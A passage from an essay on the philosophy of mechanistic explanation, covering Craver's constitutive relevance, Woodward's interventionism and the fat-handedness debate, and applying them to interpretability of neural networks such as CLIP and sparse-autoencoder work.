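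A mechanistic model can be wrong as well as incomplete. A how-possibly model describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the one that does, at least closely enough for the purpose at hand. The four particles of 1952 were a how-possibly proposal, and Hodgkin and Huxley treated them as one. Adding detail doesn't turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually one. For example, an engineer could draw complete plans for a clock that keeps the same time as the one on the wall and still be wrong about what is inside the wall clock.

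A purely phenomenal model describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and what modifies the relation between them, but not the relevant causal structure inside. An extreme case is the claim that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power. LIME's linear formula for the loan applicant is also a phenomenal model, though a more useful one. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn of a "Re-description Fallacy" in debates about AI, where people try to settle what a language model can do by pointing out that it predicts the next token or multiplies matrices. Both descriptions are correct, but neither identifies the causal pathways behind a particular capacity.

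In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement (3M), a test for distinguishing explanatory models in neuroscience from models that only redescribe a phenomenon. In a successful explanatory model, the variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between components. When the Hodgkin-Huxley equations were published in 1952, V (the membrane voltage) and the driving forces met this requirement, but the variables n, m and h corresponded to nothing anyone had identified. Today we can map n fairly well, but m and h only roughly.

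Many readers took 3M to mean that an explanatory model must include every detail of the mechanism. Craver and Kaplan rejected this reading in 2020 and restated the requirement as "some details are necessary", meaning that a constitutive explanation must convey at least some information about the underlying mechanism. In this weaker form, 3M rules out very little. The 1952 equations would pass, since they already contained the membrane and the ion flows, and Craver's complaint would then be about how much they explained. The stronger 2011 wording is more useful for judging whether a particular variable in a model stands for something real.

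### Are explanations in the world or in our accounts of it?

The word "explain" can apply to an account, as when a lecture explains the tides, or to a cause, as when the moon's gravity explains them. Philosophers who take the ontic view build on the second use. Salmon held that explanations appeal to the actual mechanism in nature, and Craver has defended a version of this view. The view is attractive because it makes the correctness of an explanation depend on the facts. Even an account that satisfies everyone who hears it explains nothing if the mechanism it describes does not exist.

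On the epistemic view, explaining is something people do with representations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that scientists sometimes give incorrect mechanistic explanations. These describe mechanisms that don't operate in nature, so an explanation can't be identical with a mechanism in the world. Hearts also pumped blood long before people had a model that explained how. Such a model may be a diagram, a description, a set of equations or a physical object.

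The epistemic view focuses on how explanations help people reason. Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that biologists often read a paper's abstract and then jump to the figures, because a diagram shows many simultaneous interactions together. They cite Christian de Duve's recollection of how he discovered the lysosome, a compartment of the cell. When an experiment on a liver enzyme failed unexpectedly, he remembered Albert Claude's diagrams of granules clumping in acid and concluded that the enzyme was probably attached to a structure in the cell.

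The entry on mechanisms attributes much of the quarrel to a confusion between what an explanation refers to and how people convey it. Nobody on the ontic side denies that scientists use models, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen agree that a correct model must accurately describe relevant aspects of a real mechanism. Still, the two views can lead to different diagnoses of a bad explanation. Millière and Buckner imagine a complete mathematical description of a language model as one enormous composite function, and judge that it would be useless for explaining what the network does in a specific context. A defender of the epistemic view can say that the description fails because no human can reason with it, while a defender of the ontic view will say that it fails to separate the few causally relevant facts from millions of irrelevant ones. The difference matters in practice because software that answered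 queries about the function might fix the first problem without fixing the second.

Eric Hochstein argues that most explanations need several models, each with its own idealisations, so combining them would produce contradictions. If he is right, no single representation is the explanation, and scientists have to judge which model to trust for each feature of the mechanism.

### Does more detail make an explanation better?

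In 2013 Levy and Bechtel accused mechanists of assuming that the more detail a model contains, the better it explains. They argued that leaving out detail often reveals how a mechanism is organised. They focused on patterns of connection that recur in very different systems and have similar effects in each.

A feed-forward loop, common in the gene networks of bacteria, is a pattern of this kind. Component A activates B, and C switches on only when A and B are both active. B takes time to build up, so if A is active only briefly, B never reaches the level needed to switch on C. If A stays active, C switches on after a delay. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. Naming the proteins that play the three roles wouldn't improve this explanation. Levy and Bechtel would add that the same explanation applies to an electronic circuit with the same connections.

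Craver and Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that they had never held the view attributed to them and want only relevant details. Their standard of completeness is the mechanism itself, which contains all and only the parts, activities and organisational features that matter for the phenomenon. A model that captured all of these would be "Salmon-complete". They add that no working scientist needs such a model and that a less complete one may explain very well. The entry on mechanisms likewise says that the attack on detail targets a caricature, though Craver, a party to the dispute, co-wrote it. The entry also concedes that some of its authors worry that research in the name of mechanism often chases ever finer data with the latest tools, and that treating completeness as a norm may encourage this.

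Both sides agree that the protein names in the feed-forward loop are irrelevant when the phenomenon is the filtering of brief signals, and a Salmon-complete model would omit them too. If a biologist wants to know why one bacterium ignores signals shorter than a certain length, the rate at which its particular protein B accumulates becomes relevant. The two sides disagree about leaving out details that do make a causal difference. For Craver and Kaplan, a model that omits them contains less explanatory information than it could, however convenient it may be. Levy and Bechtel can reply that the omission has its own benefit, because only the sparser model shows that a bacterium and a circuit behave alike for the same reason.

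## How is it decided which parts belong to a mechanism?

Whenever blood circulates through a healthy body, the chambers of the heart contract, the heart makes a double sound, and the heart muscle receives oxygen. Only the contractions push the blood. The sound is a side effect of the valves closing, and blood would flow just as well through a silent heart. Oxygen is a background condition, since the heart muscle needs it to contract but the liver and the brain also need it to work.

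Something can therefore accompany circulation, or be located in the heart, without being part of the mechanism. The heart contains fat, for example, that plays no part in pumping. Craver called the relation that distinguishes a mechanism's components from background conditions and things that are merely present "constitutive relevance". His book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a criterion for it that builds on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation.

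### Woodward's account of causation

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets X to a chosen value from outside and can change Y only through X. Suppose storms follow on 20% of all days but on 70% of the days when a barometer's needle reads "low". Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 70%, but someone who pushes the needle to "low" by hand should still put it at 20%, because the air pressure no longer determines where the needle points. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with a "do" operator, writing P(storm | low) = 0.7 for seeing the low reading and P(storm | do(low)) = 0.2 for setting it.

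The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward wrote, gives four conditions that a manipulation I must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

1. I alone determines the value of X, so the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a drug breaks this condition if they recover because they expect to, and not because of the drug.
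3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to push the needle breaks this condition.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

These conditions mention causes, so Woodward can't claim to define causation in non-causal terms. He argues that this is harmless, because one can check the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y.

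Two causal hypotheses can agree about every observation and still disagree about interventions. Let x be the input to some system, p the activity of a part, and z the output, and suppose that

p = 2x + u and z = x + 3p + v,

where u and v stand for influences that nobody measures. Substituting the first equation into the second gives z = 7x + w, where w = 3u + v. Someone who only records x, p and z can't tell whether the part contributes to the output or whether the output depends on x and w alone. An experimenter can find out by raising p by one unit while leaving everything else as it was. If the part contributes, z rises by 3, and otherwise it stays the same.

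### Mutual manipulability

Craver's criterion for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism is mutual manipulability. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) states that a thing's activity is constitutively relevant to a system's behaviour if the thing is part of the system, some intervention on its activity changes the system's behaviour, and some intervention on the system's behaviour changes its activity.

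The heart's contractions clearly pass the test in both directions, since a drug that slows them slows the circulation, and running speeds up both. The heart's sounds fail in one direction. Running changes them, but damping them without touching the valves would not change the flow of blood. The heart's oxygen supply seems to pass in both directions, because cutting it off stops the circulation and running brings more oxygen to the heart muscle. But the oxygen content of the surrounding air passes in only one, since running doesn't alter it. Whether a background condition passes may therefore depend on how one describes it.

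It is also unclear what follows when a part passes the test in only one direction. Craver wrote that a part is irrelevant if it fails in both directions, and Craver and colleagues take this to leave mixed cases undecided. But Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that Craver's book excludes some parts because they fail in one direction. For example, blood flow in the brain changes when people perform mental tasks, but Craver denied that these changes belong to the mechanism for performing the tasks. A criterion that left such cases undecided could never exclude side effects, because they change when the whole changes.

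### Three kinds of experiment

Craver took the idea of testing in both directions from neuroscience. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) describes research on how rodents learn their surroundings. Researchers suspected that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a map, and that the map depends on long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of connections between neurons. LTP seemed to depend on the NMDA receptor, a protein in the membrane of the receiving neuron. Magnesium ions block the receptor's channel while that neuron is inactive. If the neuron is active when the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to the receptor, the magnesium leaves the channel, calcium flows in, and a series of reactions strengthens the connection.

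An activation experiment starts the whole system and records what one part does. In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from neurons in the hippocampus while rats moved through a maze. Certain neurons, now called place cells, fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular spot facing a particular way. Later researchers recorded 70 to 150 neurons at once and could work out the rat's path from their firing. The rat still might not use these cells to find its way, because some other process could cause both the navigation and the firing, just as a drop in air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm.

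An interference experiment involves disabling a part and observing the whole. In 1996, researchers deleted a gene for the NMDA receptor in a single region of the mouse hippocampus. The connections there no longer showed LTP under normal conditions, and the place cells responded to larger and less sharply bounded areas. In a pool with a platform hidden under the water, ordinary mice soon learned to swim straight to the platform, while the altered mice swam around at random. But deleting the gene may also have harmed the cells in ways that disturbed memory without involving LTP.

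A stimulation experiment, which Craver at first called "additive", triggers or strengthens a part. In 1999, Tang and colleagues bred mice that, as adults, made more of a receptor subunit that normally predominates in young animals. More current flowed through the receptors, LTP resembled that of young mice, and the animals learned faster and remembered for longer than ordinary adults. This result helps with the weaknesses of the other two kinds of experiment. Accidental damage would be unlikely to improve memory, and a hidden common cause would not explain why changing the receptors changed memory. Craver concludes that one should judge the three kinds of experiment together, since each has weaknesses that the others can make up for.

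### The fat-handedness objection

Activation experiments, which were meant to supply the half of mutual manipulability that runs from the whole to the part, can't do so because nobody can intervene on a whole in Woodward's sense, as Baumgartner and Gebharter argued in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016). Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of certain cells releasing potassium ions, losing their internal pressure and collapsing.

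The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes too, so whatever causes the folding must also change at least some of the cells. If the touch changed the cells by causing the folding, or caused the folding by changing the cells, a whole and its own part would be cause and effect, which most mechanists reject. As the philosopher David Lewis observed, speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. The touch must therefore affect the folding and the cells by separate routes, which violates Woodward's second condition. A manipulation that influences its effect by more than one route is called "fat-handed".

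The problem doesn't arise for interventions on parts. An experimenter can block the potassium channels in a few cells, and this may or may not affect the leaf. But mutual manipulability also requires interventions on the whole. If it is a necessary condition for constitutive relevance, the objection implies that no mechanism has any components. If it is only a sufficient condition, as Craver maintains, this doesn't follow, but nobody can ever use the condition to show that a part is a component.

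Bert Leuridan argued in 2012 that anyone who adopts Woodward's account should treat constitutive relevance as causation that runs both ways between wholes and parts. The mimosa's folding and the collapse of its cells would then influence each other instantly while overlapping in space and time. This is very unlike ordinary causation, and few mechanists have accepted his view.

Woodward instead relaxed his conditions in 2011, so that an intervention on X may also affect Y through what X consists of. Touching the mimosa then counts as an intervention on the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that, under the relaxed conditions, the folding and the cells still count as causes of each other. They suggest adding a condition that a change in a cause must, at least sometimes, come strictly before the change in its effect. Neither would then count as a cause of the other, because the folding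 always overlaps in time with what happens in the cells.

This makes the theory consistent but leaves it without evidence. A touch that affected the leaf and the cells by separate routes would make them change together even if the cells had nothing to do with the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore look at many causes of folding. If the folding and the changes in the cells were separate effects of the touch, researchers should eventually find something that folds the leaf without affecting the cells. If every cause they find also affects the cells, the best explanation is that the folding consists of what the cells do. This inference is reasonable, but discovering one cause that folds the leaf without affecting the cells could overturn it.

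### From input to output

Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but deny that neuroscientists try to. Their example is the worm *C. elegans*, which moves backwards when something touches its head. When an experimenter taps the head and records from a neuron called ALML, the tap is the input that starts a process, the neuron fires during it, and the backward movement is the output. The experimenter acts on the input, not on the whole retreat. All the causal relations hold between separate stages of the process, so none of them connects a whole with its own part.

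They replace mutual manipulability with a criterion called matched interlevel experiments. To show that the neuron's firing is constitutively relevant to the retreat, it is enough to establish four things:

- **Interference:** if the experimenter taps the head but prevents the neuron from firing, the retreat changes or fails to occur.
- **Stimulation:** if the experimenter makes the neuron fire, the worm retreats.
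- **Activation:** when a tap makes the worm retreat, the neuron fires.
- **Matching:** the firing that the experimenter prevents or produces is of the same kind as the firing that follows a tap, and the values overlap.

The matching requirement is new, and it rules out some mistaken inferences. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 pulses per second. The experiment doesn't show that the bursts have any effect, even though the neuron could be called "activated" both times. The values of the activities must also overlap. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never makes the neuron fire fast enough for that. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind, or of how much their values must overlap.

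When the experiments succeed, they show that the input causes the part's activity and that this activity helps cause the output. Craver and colleagues hold that constitutive relevance is just this position between input and output, which they call causal betweenness. In the equations above, causal betweenness means that p depends on x and z depends on p.

The new criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and they give two examples of components it misses. One is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the part of the frame that holds the axle between the pedals. The bicycle won't go without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle by acting on the bracket alone. The other is a kidney. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no measurable effect.

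The bracket makes it harder to exclude background conditions. Craver and colleagues count it as a component, while the heart's oxygen supply was supposed to be a background condition. But oxygen gives a similar result, since circulation fails without it and extra oxygen will not start a stopped heart. Interference and stimulation therefore can't distinguish the component from the background condition, so another criterion is needed, perhaps how specific the contribution is to the phenomenon.

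### What remains disputed

Baumgartner and Casini argue that the new criterion gives up what made constitutive relevance distinctive. The phenomenon is now the relation between the tap and the retreat, and a tap makes use of that relation without changing it. To change it, an experimenter would have to do something like rewire the worm's brain. They say this leaves only the ordinary search for causes between an input and an output. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) examines experiments on the action potential and similarly concludes that experiments meeting the new criterion establish causal mediation, meaning that one thing affects another by way of a third. There is then no need to add a separate relation of constitution. The paper still considers mechanistic explanation powerful, and attributes that power to good methods for investigating complicated causal structures. Someone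 who mainly wants to know which parts produce a behaviour can probably accept that a separate relation of constitution is unnecessary.

Their other complaint, which matters more in practice, is that a criterion that is only sufficient can never show that a part is not a component, whereas Craver's book had judged explanations by whether they included all and only the relevant parts. The new criterion also drops the requirement that a component be inside the system. Baumgartner and Casini report that Smart has used it to argue that a wearable holographic device, together with its holograms, is a component of human thinking about protein structure. They defend a rival, the No De-Coupling theory, which keeps constitution distinct from causation and can also rule parts out.

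### Applying the criterion to a network

Woodward's account applies to artificial networks as well as to brains, as Millière and Buckner argue, because researchers can alter a network's parts one at a time and observe what happens to its output. The attention heads that pick up written words in CLIP can serve as an example. Someone who claims that these heads are components must first state the phenomenon with its input and output, for instance that a paper label reading "phone" changes CLIP's answer for a photograph of an apple from "apple" to "phone". The claim then needs the following evidence:

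- **Activation:** the heads' activations change when the label is present and CLIP answers "phone".
- **Interference:** suppressing the heads' contribution while the label stays in the picture makes "phone" less likely.
- **Stimulation:** giving the heads the activations that go with the label, while CLIP processes an unlabelled apple, makes "phone" more likely.
- **Matching:** the activations that the experimenter removes or imposes are ones that the heads produce on relevant images.
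- **No other route:** the manipulation affects the answer only by way of the heads.

Ablation is a form of interference, and activation patching can be used for either interference or stimulation. Hufe and colleagues obtained interference evidence by removing the contribution of selected heads, while their probes provided at most activation evidence.

Some of Woodward's conditions are easier to meet in a neural network than in a mouse. An experimenter can run the same image twice and, the second time, set one activation to an exact value without changing anything earlier in the calculation. The experimenter still has to choose that value carefully, because the component may never take a value such as zero on a real image, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the component's usual role.

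An attention head may be part of a mechanism even if suppressing it has no effect, because another head may do the same job, just as one kidney can compensate for the loss of the other. Suppressing both heads together would test this. A neuron's bias has the same value for every input, so no activation experiment can identify it as a component, even if changing it would ruin the network's answers.

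## Does a neural network contain mechanisms in this sense?

Asking whether an attention head is a component assumes that a network can have components. A heart valve has a place, a shape and a weight, whereas an attention head is a block of numbers in a file, with a rule for using them. Some critics doubt that anything so abstract can be part of a mechanism. Others accept that mechanisms can have abstract parts but doubt that a trained network divides into parts.

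### Parts made of numbers

CLIP gives the same answers on a laptop and on a rack of graphics chips, and a person could in principle work them out with pencil and paper. Philosophers call a process medium-independent if we can describe it fully without mentioning what carries it out. Addition, unlike digestion, is medium-independent.

Rabiza explains why this worries strict mechanists. In his 2007 book, Craver required a complete mechanistic explanation to cover all the causally relevant parts, without gaps or placeholders, but the specification of a neural network covers no physical parts. Ordinary computers simulate the neurons by multiplying matrices, and only rare "neuromorphic" chips contain a physical unit for each neuron.

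One of Rabiza's answers comes from Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver, who argued in 2011 that a functional description is a mechanism sketch. It leaves out the physical structure but limits what that structure can be. A machine that runs a network needs distinguishable states for the activations it is working with, and it must change them according to the network's rules. A light switch could not run CLIP because it has only two positions. Rabiza considers such a sketch sufficient for explainable AI, since physical details seldom help to evaluate or improve an algorithm.

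This answer works, though "sketch" suggests a less complete explanation than the one we have. Filling the gaps in a sketch should improve it. Adding the transistors to an explanation of why CLIP calls a labelled apple a phone would not, because CLIP would make the same mistake on chips of a quite different design. Craver and Kaplan ask only for details relevant to the phenomenon, so by their standard the explanation can leave the transistors out. The transistors become relevant when the phenomenon is, for example, a model's speed. Rabiza mentions a large language model running on a smartphone, and someone might well want to know why it answers so slowly.

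Rabiza also argues that computing systems are functional mechanisms, whose parts we identify by their function rather than their material. Piccinini extends this to systems that exist only on paper. His example is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. We can explain its computations by what the tape and the device do, without building one. Rabiza treats a mathematically defined network in the same way, and says it relates to a running network as a triangle in geometry relates to a triangular object.

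The comparison with Turing machines is weak. The definition of a Turing machine places the tape and the device in space and time, so it describes an imaginary physical object. A network defined as a mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs, and nothing in it happens before or after anything else. Mechanists don't count mathematical proofs as mechanisms, and a function that nobody computes seems to belong in the same category as proofs.

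Experimenters work on running programs, not uncomputed functions. To ablate an attention head, they let a program run, overwrite some stored numbers and let it continue. Mechanisms therefore belong to running networks, and the mathematics describes what all the runs have in common. A memory cell may hold part of one head's output and, a moment later, part of another's, so a head has no lasting place in the machine. Mechanists can accept this, because they already accept components that are short-lived or scattered across a system. But while a surgeon can see the edges of a heart valve, only the calculation can show where one part of a network ends and the next begins, and it may not divide neatly.

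### Do networks come apart?

The economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. His example was a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Uneven temperatures soon even out within each room but take much longer to even out across the building. Someone can therefore predict the temperatures in one room in the short run while ignoring the other rooms, and in the long run needs to consider only the other rooms' average temperatures.

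According to *Emergence in the brain, Part I* (2023), much of neuroscience, including functional MRI research and the study of brain damage, assumes that the brain is made of separate parts with their own functions. This would let researchers study each part until they know what it does. *Emergence in the brain, Part II* gives artificial networks as a familiar example of a system that isn't divided this way. Training adjusts a network's undifferentiated units together, so the resulting functions are spread over many of them. If every neuron in a layer of 512 connects to every neuron in another layer of the same size, there are 262,144 weights between the layers and no clear boundaries dividing the neurons into groups.

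Polysemantic neurons, such as the one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, seem to confirm this. Researchers call the overlap that may produce them superposition. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and there are more directions than neurons. Suppose that part of a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a picture contains fur, wheels or writing. It could add a different pair of numbers for each feature:

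fur = (1, 0), wheels = (−0.5, 0.87), writing = (−0.5, −0.87).

These pairs have equal length and lie 120° apart when drawn as arrows. To read a feature back, a later neuron multiplies each stored number by the corresponding number in the feature's pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. For a picture that contains only wheels, the wheels neuron computes (−0.5)(−0.5) + (0.87)(0.87), or about 1. The fur neuron computes (1)(−0.5) + (0)(0.87) = −0.5, which becomes 0.

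| In the picture | Stored numbers | Fur reads | Wheels reads | Writing reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails when features occur together, so it suits features that rarely do. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of the features contain more than one.

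An experimenter might treat the two stored numbers as the parts. Setting the first number to zero deletes fur and reduces wheels and writing to 0.75, so this number seems to be a component of all three features. The experimenter could instead treat the features as the parts, and remove fur by reading off its strength, multiplying fur's pair by that strength and subtracting the result from the stored numbers. In a picture of wheels alone, fur reads 0, so the subtraction changes nothing. In a picture with fur and wheels, wheels reads 0.75 after the subtraction, instead of the 1 it would read without fur. The network therefore divides badly into stored numbers and fairly well into features. How well it divides into features depends on which ones occur together in the data.

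Real networks may store information like this. Rabiza describes research at Anthropic on a small language model, in which a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In a blind comparison, a human judge found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, but this doesn't show that the features correspond to separate parts of the model's computation.

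Some philosophers, whom Burnston calls holists in *Getting over Atomism* (2021), think mechanistic explanation fails for complex systems, however we choose the parts. They argue that these systems can't be decomposed because what a part does depends on context, including its continual interaction with other parts and the network around it. Burnston replies that this context-dependence counts only against "atomism", roughly the assumption that each part has a fixed function regardless of what the rest of the system is doing. An attention head that tracks written words in some images and something else in others would violate atomism, but it could still be a component of the mechanism behind CLIP's mistake with the apple, because mechanists look for the components of a particular phenomenon.

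Kästner and Crook treat decomposability as a matter of degree and hold that researchers can find out how far a network decomposes only by seriously trying to decompose it. They don't expect functions to line up with neurons or layers. They cite Carlos Zednik's point that better methods keep expanding the range of systems people can usefully decompose. Their main evidence is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image network. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, yet its discoverers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

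This reply is sensible but incomplete. If every failure to find parts shows only that researchers should look for different parts, no result could count against decomposability. One sign that a behaviour cannot be decomposed would be that any accurate account of its parts and their interactions is about as long as the list of weights. The curve circuit is also weak evidence about how a language model constructs an argument, because it comes from the early layers of a vision network, where one would expect to find simple shapes.

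A general theory might settle some of this without a search through one network after another. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four assumptions behind the search for parts: features correspond to directions in activation space, features and circuits have a definite location, each of them matters for only a small fraction of inputs, and complex computations consist of simpler ones. They hope to derive mathematically when these assumptions hold.

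### Explanations without parts

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". It describes training using a few large-scale quantities, as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Despite its name, the theory therefore isn't mechanistic in the philosophers' sense.

Neural scaling laws are probably the best-known results of this kind. Within a family of networks, the error on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the computing power used. For size N, the law has the form

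error ≈ a·N^(−α).

If α were 0.1, a network ten times as large would have about 79% of the smaller network's error. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the exponents reliably from the data and the network's design. For now, a scaling law resembles the ratio of oxygen to ATP in respiration, in that both are regularities that need explaining.

Research on the "edge of stability" explains more. In the simplest form of training, each step changes a weight w by subtracting the slope of the error multiplied by a step size η. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, the error is ½λw², where λ measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope is then λw, and one step turns w into

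w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

With step size η = 0.1 and curvature λ = 15, each step multiplies the weight w by −0.5, so w settles towards zero. With λ = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so its swings keep growing. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train typical networks with a fixed step size, using all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature climbs to about 2/η and stays there. Later work explains that training doesn't break down at this point because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. These dynamics and their explanation don't depend on which circuits the network is learning.

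Other explanations are geometric. At the end of a classifier's training, the last hidden layer's activations for each class cluster tightly, and the centres of the clusters are all the same distance from one another. With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle. Theorists explain this pattern, called "neural collapse", by showing that it minimises the quantity that training reduces, which is a standard measure of error plus a small penalty on large weights.

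People also explain a network's behaviour by its training data and objective. For example, the words in a picture presumably often recur in its caption, so learning to read reduced CLIP's training error. Sometimes this kind of explanation is better than one that describes parts. Simon and colleagues cite image generators, some transformers and others convolutional networks, that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Describing one generator's parts would explain how it makes its picture, but not why a generator with different parts makes nearly the same one. The explanation must lie in something they share, such as the training data or a common tendency in how they learn.

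### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why this is appropriate. A cash register adds, for example, because a customer should pay the same total whatever the order of the goods. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents the numbers and what steps it takes, perhaps adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level concerns the gears or circuits that carry out the steps. Marr's levels differ from the levels of a mechanism, where the lower item is a part of the higher one, because an algorithm is a way of doing a computation and not a part of it.

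The explanation that CLIP reads written words because they help it match captions belongs to the computational level, while the claim that it uses certain heads to pick up the words belongs to the algorithmic level. These explanations conflict only if someone infers the algorithm from the task. Many algorithms can do the same task, so researchers have to examine the network to find out which one it uses.

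Theories of training fit Marr's scheme less well. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They suggest that these fields roughly match Marr's levels, with learning mechanics at the bottom. But Marr's bottom level concerns how a machine carries out an algorithm it already has, whereas learning mechanics mostly gives etiological explanations, which concern how the weights came about, as in work on the edge of stability.

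Simon and colleagues expect the two fields to help each other. Learning mechanics is too low-level to deal with meaning by itself, and mechanistic interpretability remains largely qualitative and reliant on human judgment. The fields could still clash. If the mathematics showed that features generally don't correspond to directions, many of the components researchers have reported would turn out not to exist.

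### Which explanations of a network count as mechanistic

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for explanations at Marr's algorithmic and computational levels, and regard the implementation as almost fully known. They say a mechanistic explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns only the network. A language model outputs only probabilities for the next token. Other software picks a token, feeds it back in and may also run searches or programs. Requiring explanations to be model-level excludes explanations of the whole system, including those based on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this restriction is an accident of the field's history. The restriction also conflicts with the mechanists' principle that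 the phenomenon being explained determines a mechanism's boundaries. If we want to know why an AI agent deleted a file, the mechanism probably includes the software that ran the command.

An ontic explanation refers to "real, physical entities". This condition excludes quantities that help people predict a network's behaviour but correspond to nothing in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a circuit's "efficiency", which some researchers have used to explain why certain networks suddenly start to generalise late in training. The ontic condition is the most contestable of the four, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves describe networks as abstract rather than physical and concede that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real. They could remove the contradiction by dropping "physical" and counting a feature as real if interventions on it have the effects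 that the explanation predicts.

The causal-mechanistic condition excludes explanations that cite correlations (ice cream sells better on days with shark attacks), purposes (the heart exists to pump blood) or general laws (a rod expanded because all metals expand when heated). Scaling laws therefore don't qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a causal chain without unexplained gaps. Rabiza's mechanism sketches would fail this requirement, as would any circuit with an unexplained step between its last component and the output. A complete chain is a good goal, but requiring one at the outset would disqualify most work in progress.

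Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define "falsifiable" separately. The condition presumably excludes explanations flexible enough to fit any result. It does little to distinguish mechanistic explanations from other kinds, since a scaling law can also turn out to be false.

Even together, the four conditions admit some useless explanations. A list of every multiplication and addition that CLIP performs between receiving the picture of the labelled apple and answering "phone" would meet all four, because it concerns the model, refers to activations that actually occurred, leaves no gaps and would be wrong if any number differed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a list the "straightforward explanation". They point out that it is always available and amounts to a proof that this input gives this output, but is seldom illuminating. They want explanations that compress the calculation into something people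 can use, and they leave the question of how to compare such explanations to a separate account of explanatory virtues.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi pair this definition with the Explanatory View Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They first argue that a network that handles new inputs well must have picked up regularities in its training data, so there should be a description of its workings that is shorter than a list of its answers. The ideal description of this structure, for a given range of inputs, is the "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts the network's activations at each layer as well as its output.

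To show that an ur-explanation exists, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument for believing in things like electrons. If physics were far from the truth, its successful predictions would be a miracle. Likewise, they argue, networks could hardly predict so well unless their internal structure corresponded to the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks, concluding that one that predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to the ur-explanation, which they take to be unique.

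Mariners predicted the tides without being able to explain them, so successful prediction doesn't show that the predictor has an explanation. A network may also succeed without one, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. But a network can contain a mechanism even when it is wrong about the world, since a mechanism also produced CLIP's mistake about the apple. A mechanism isn't automatically an explanation either. On the epistemic view, hearts had mechanisms but contained no explanations before people had models of them.

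The hypothesis is most plausible if it claims only that networks that generalise have an internal structure, which an explanation can describe correctly or incorrectly. The claim that only one explanation is correct needs a further argument, because two different explanations might predict the activations equally well.

A network could also contain a mechanism that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a network relies on it and people can't grasp it even with good explanations and tools. They conjecture that humans can understand most or all of what matters in a network's behaviour, but give no argument for this. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect such alien structures, and point out that scientists have often invented the concepts they needed for unfamiliar domains. That record is encouraging, but it comes mostly from research on living things,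 not on networks trained on more text than anyone could read.

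## How is a mechanism found in a trained network?

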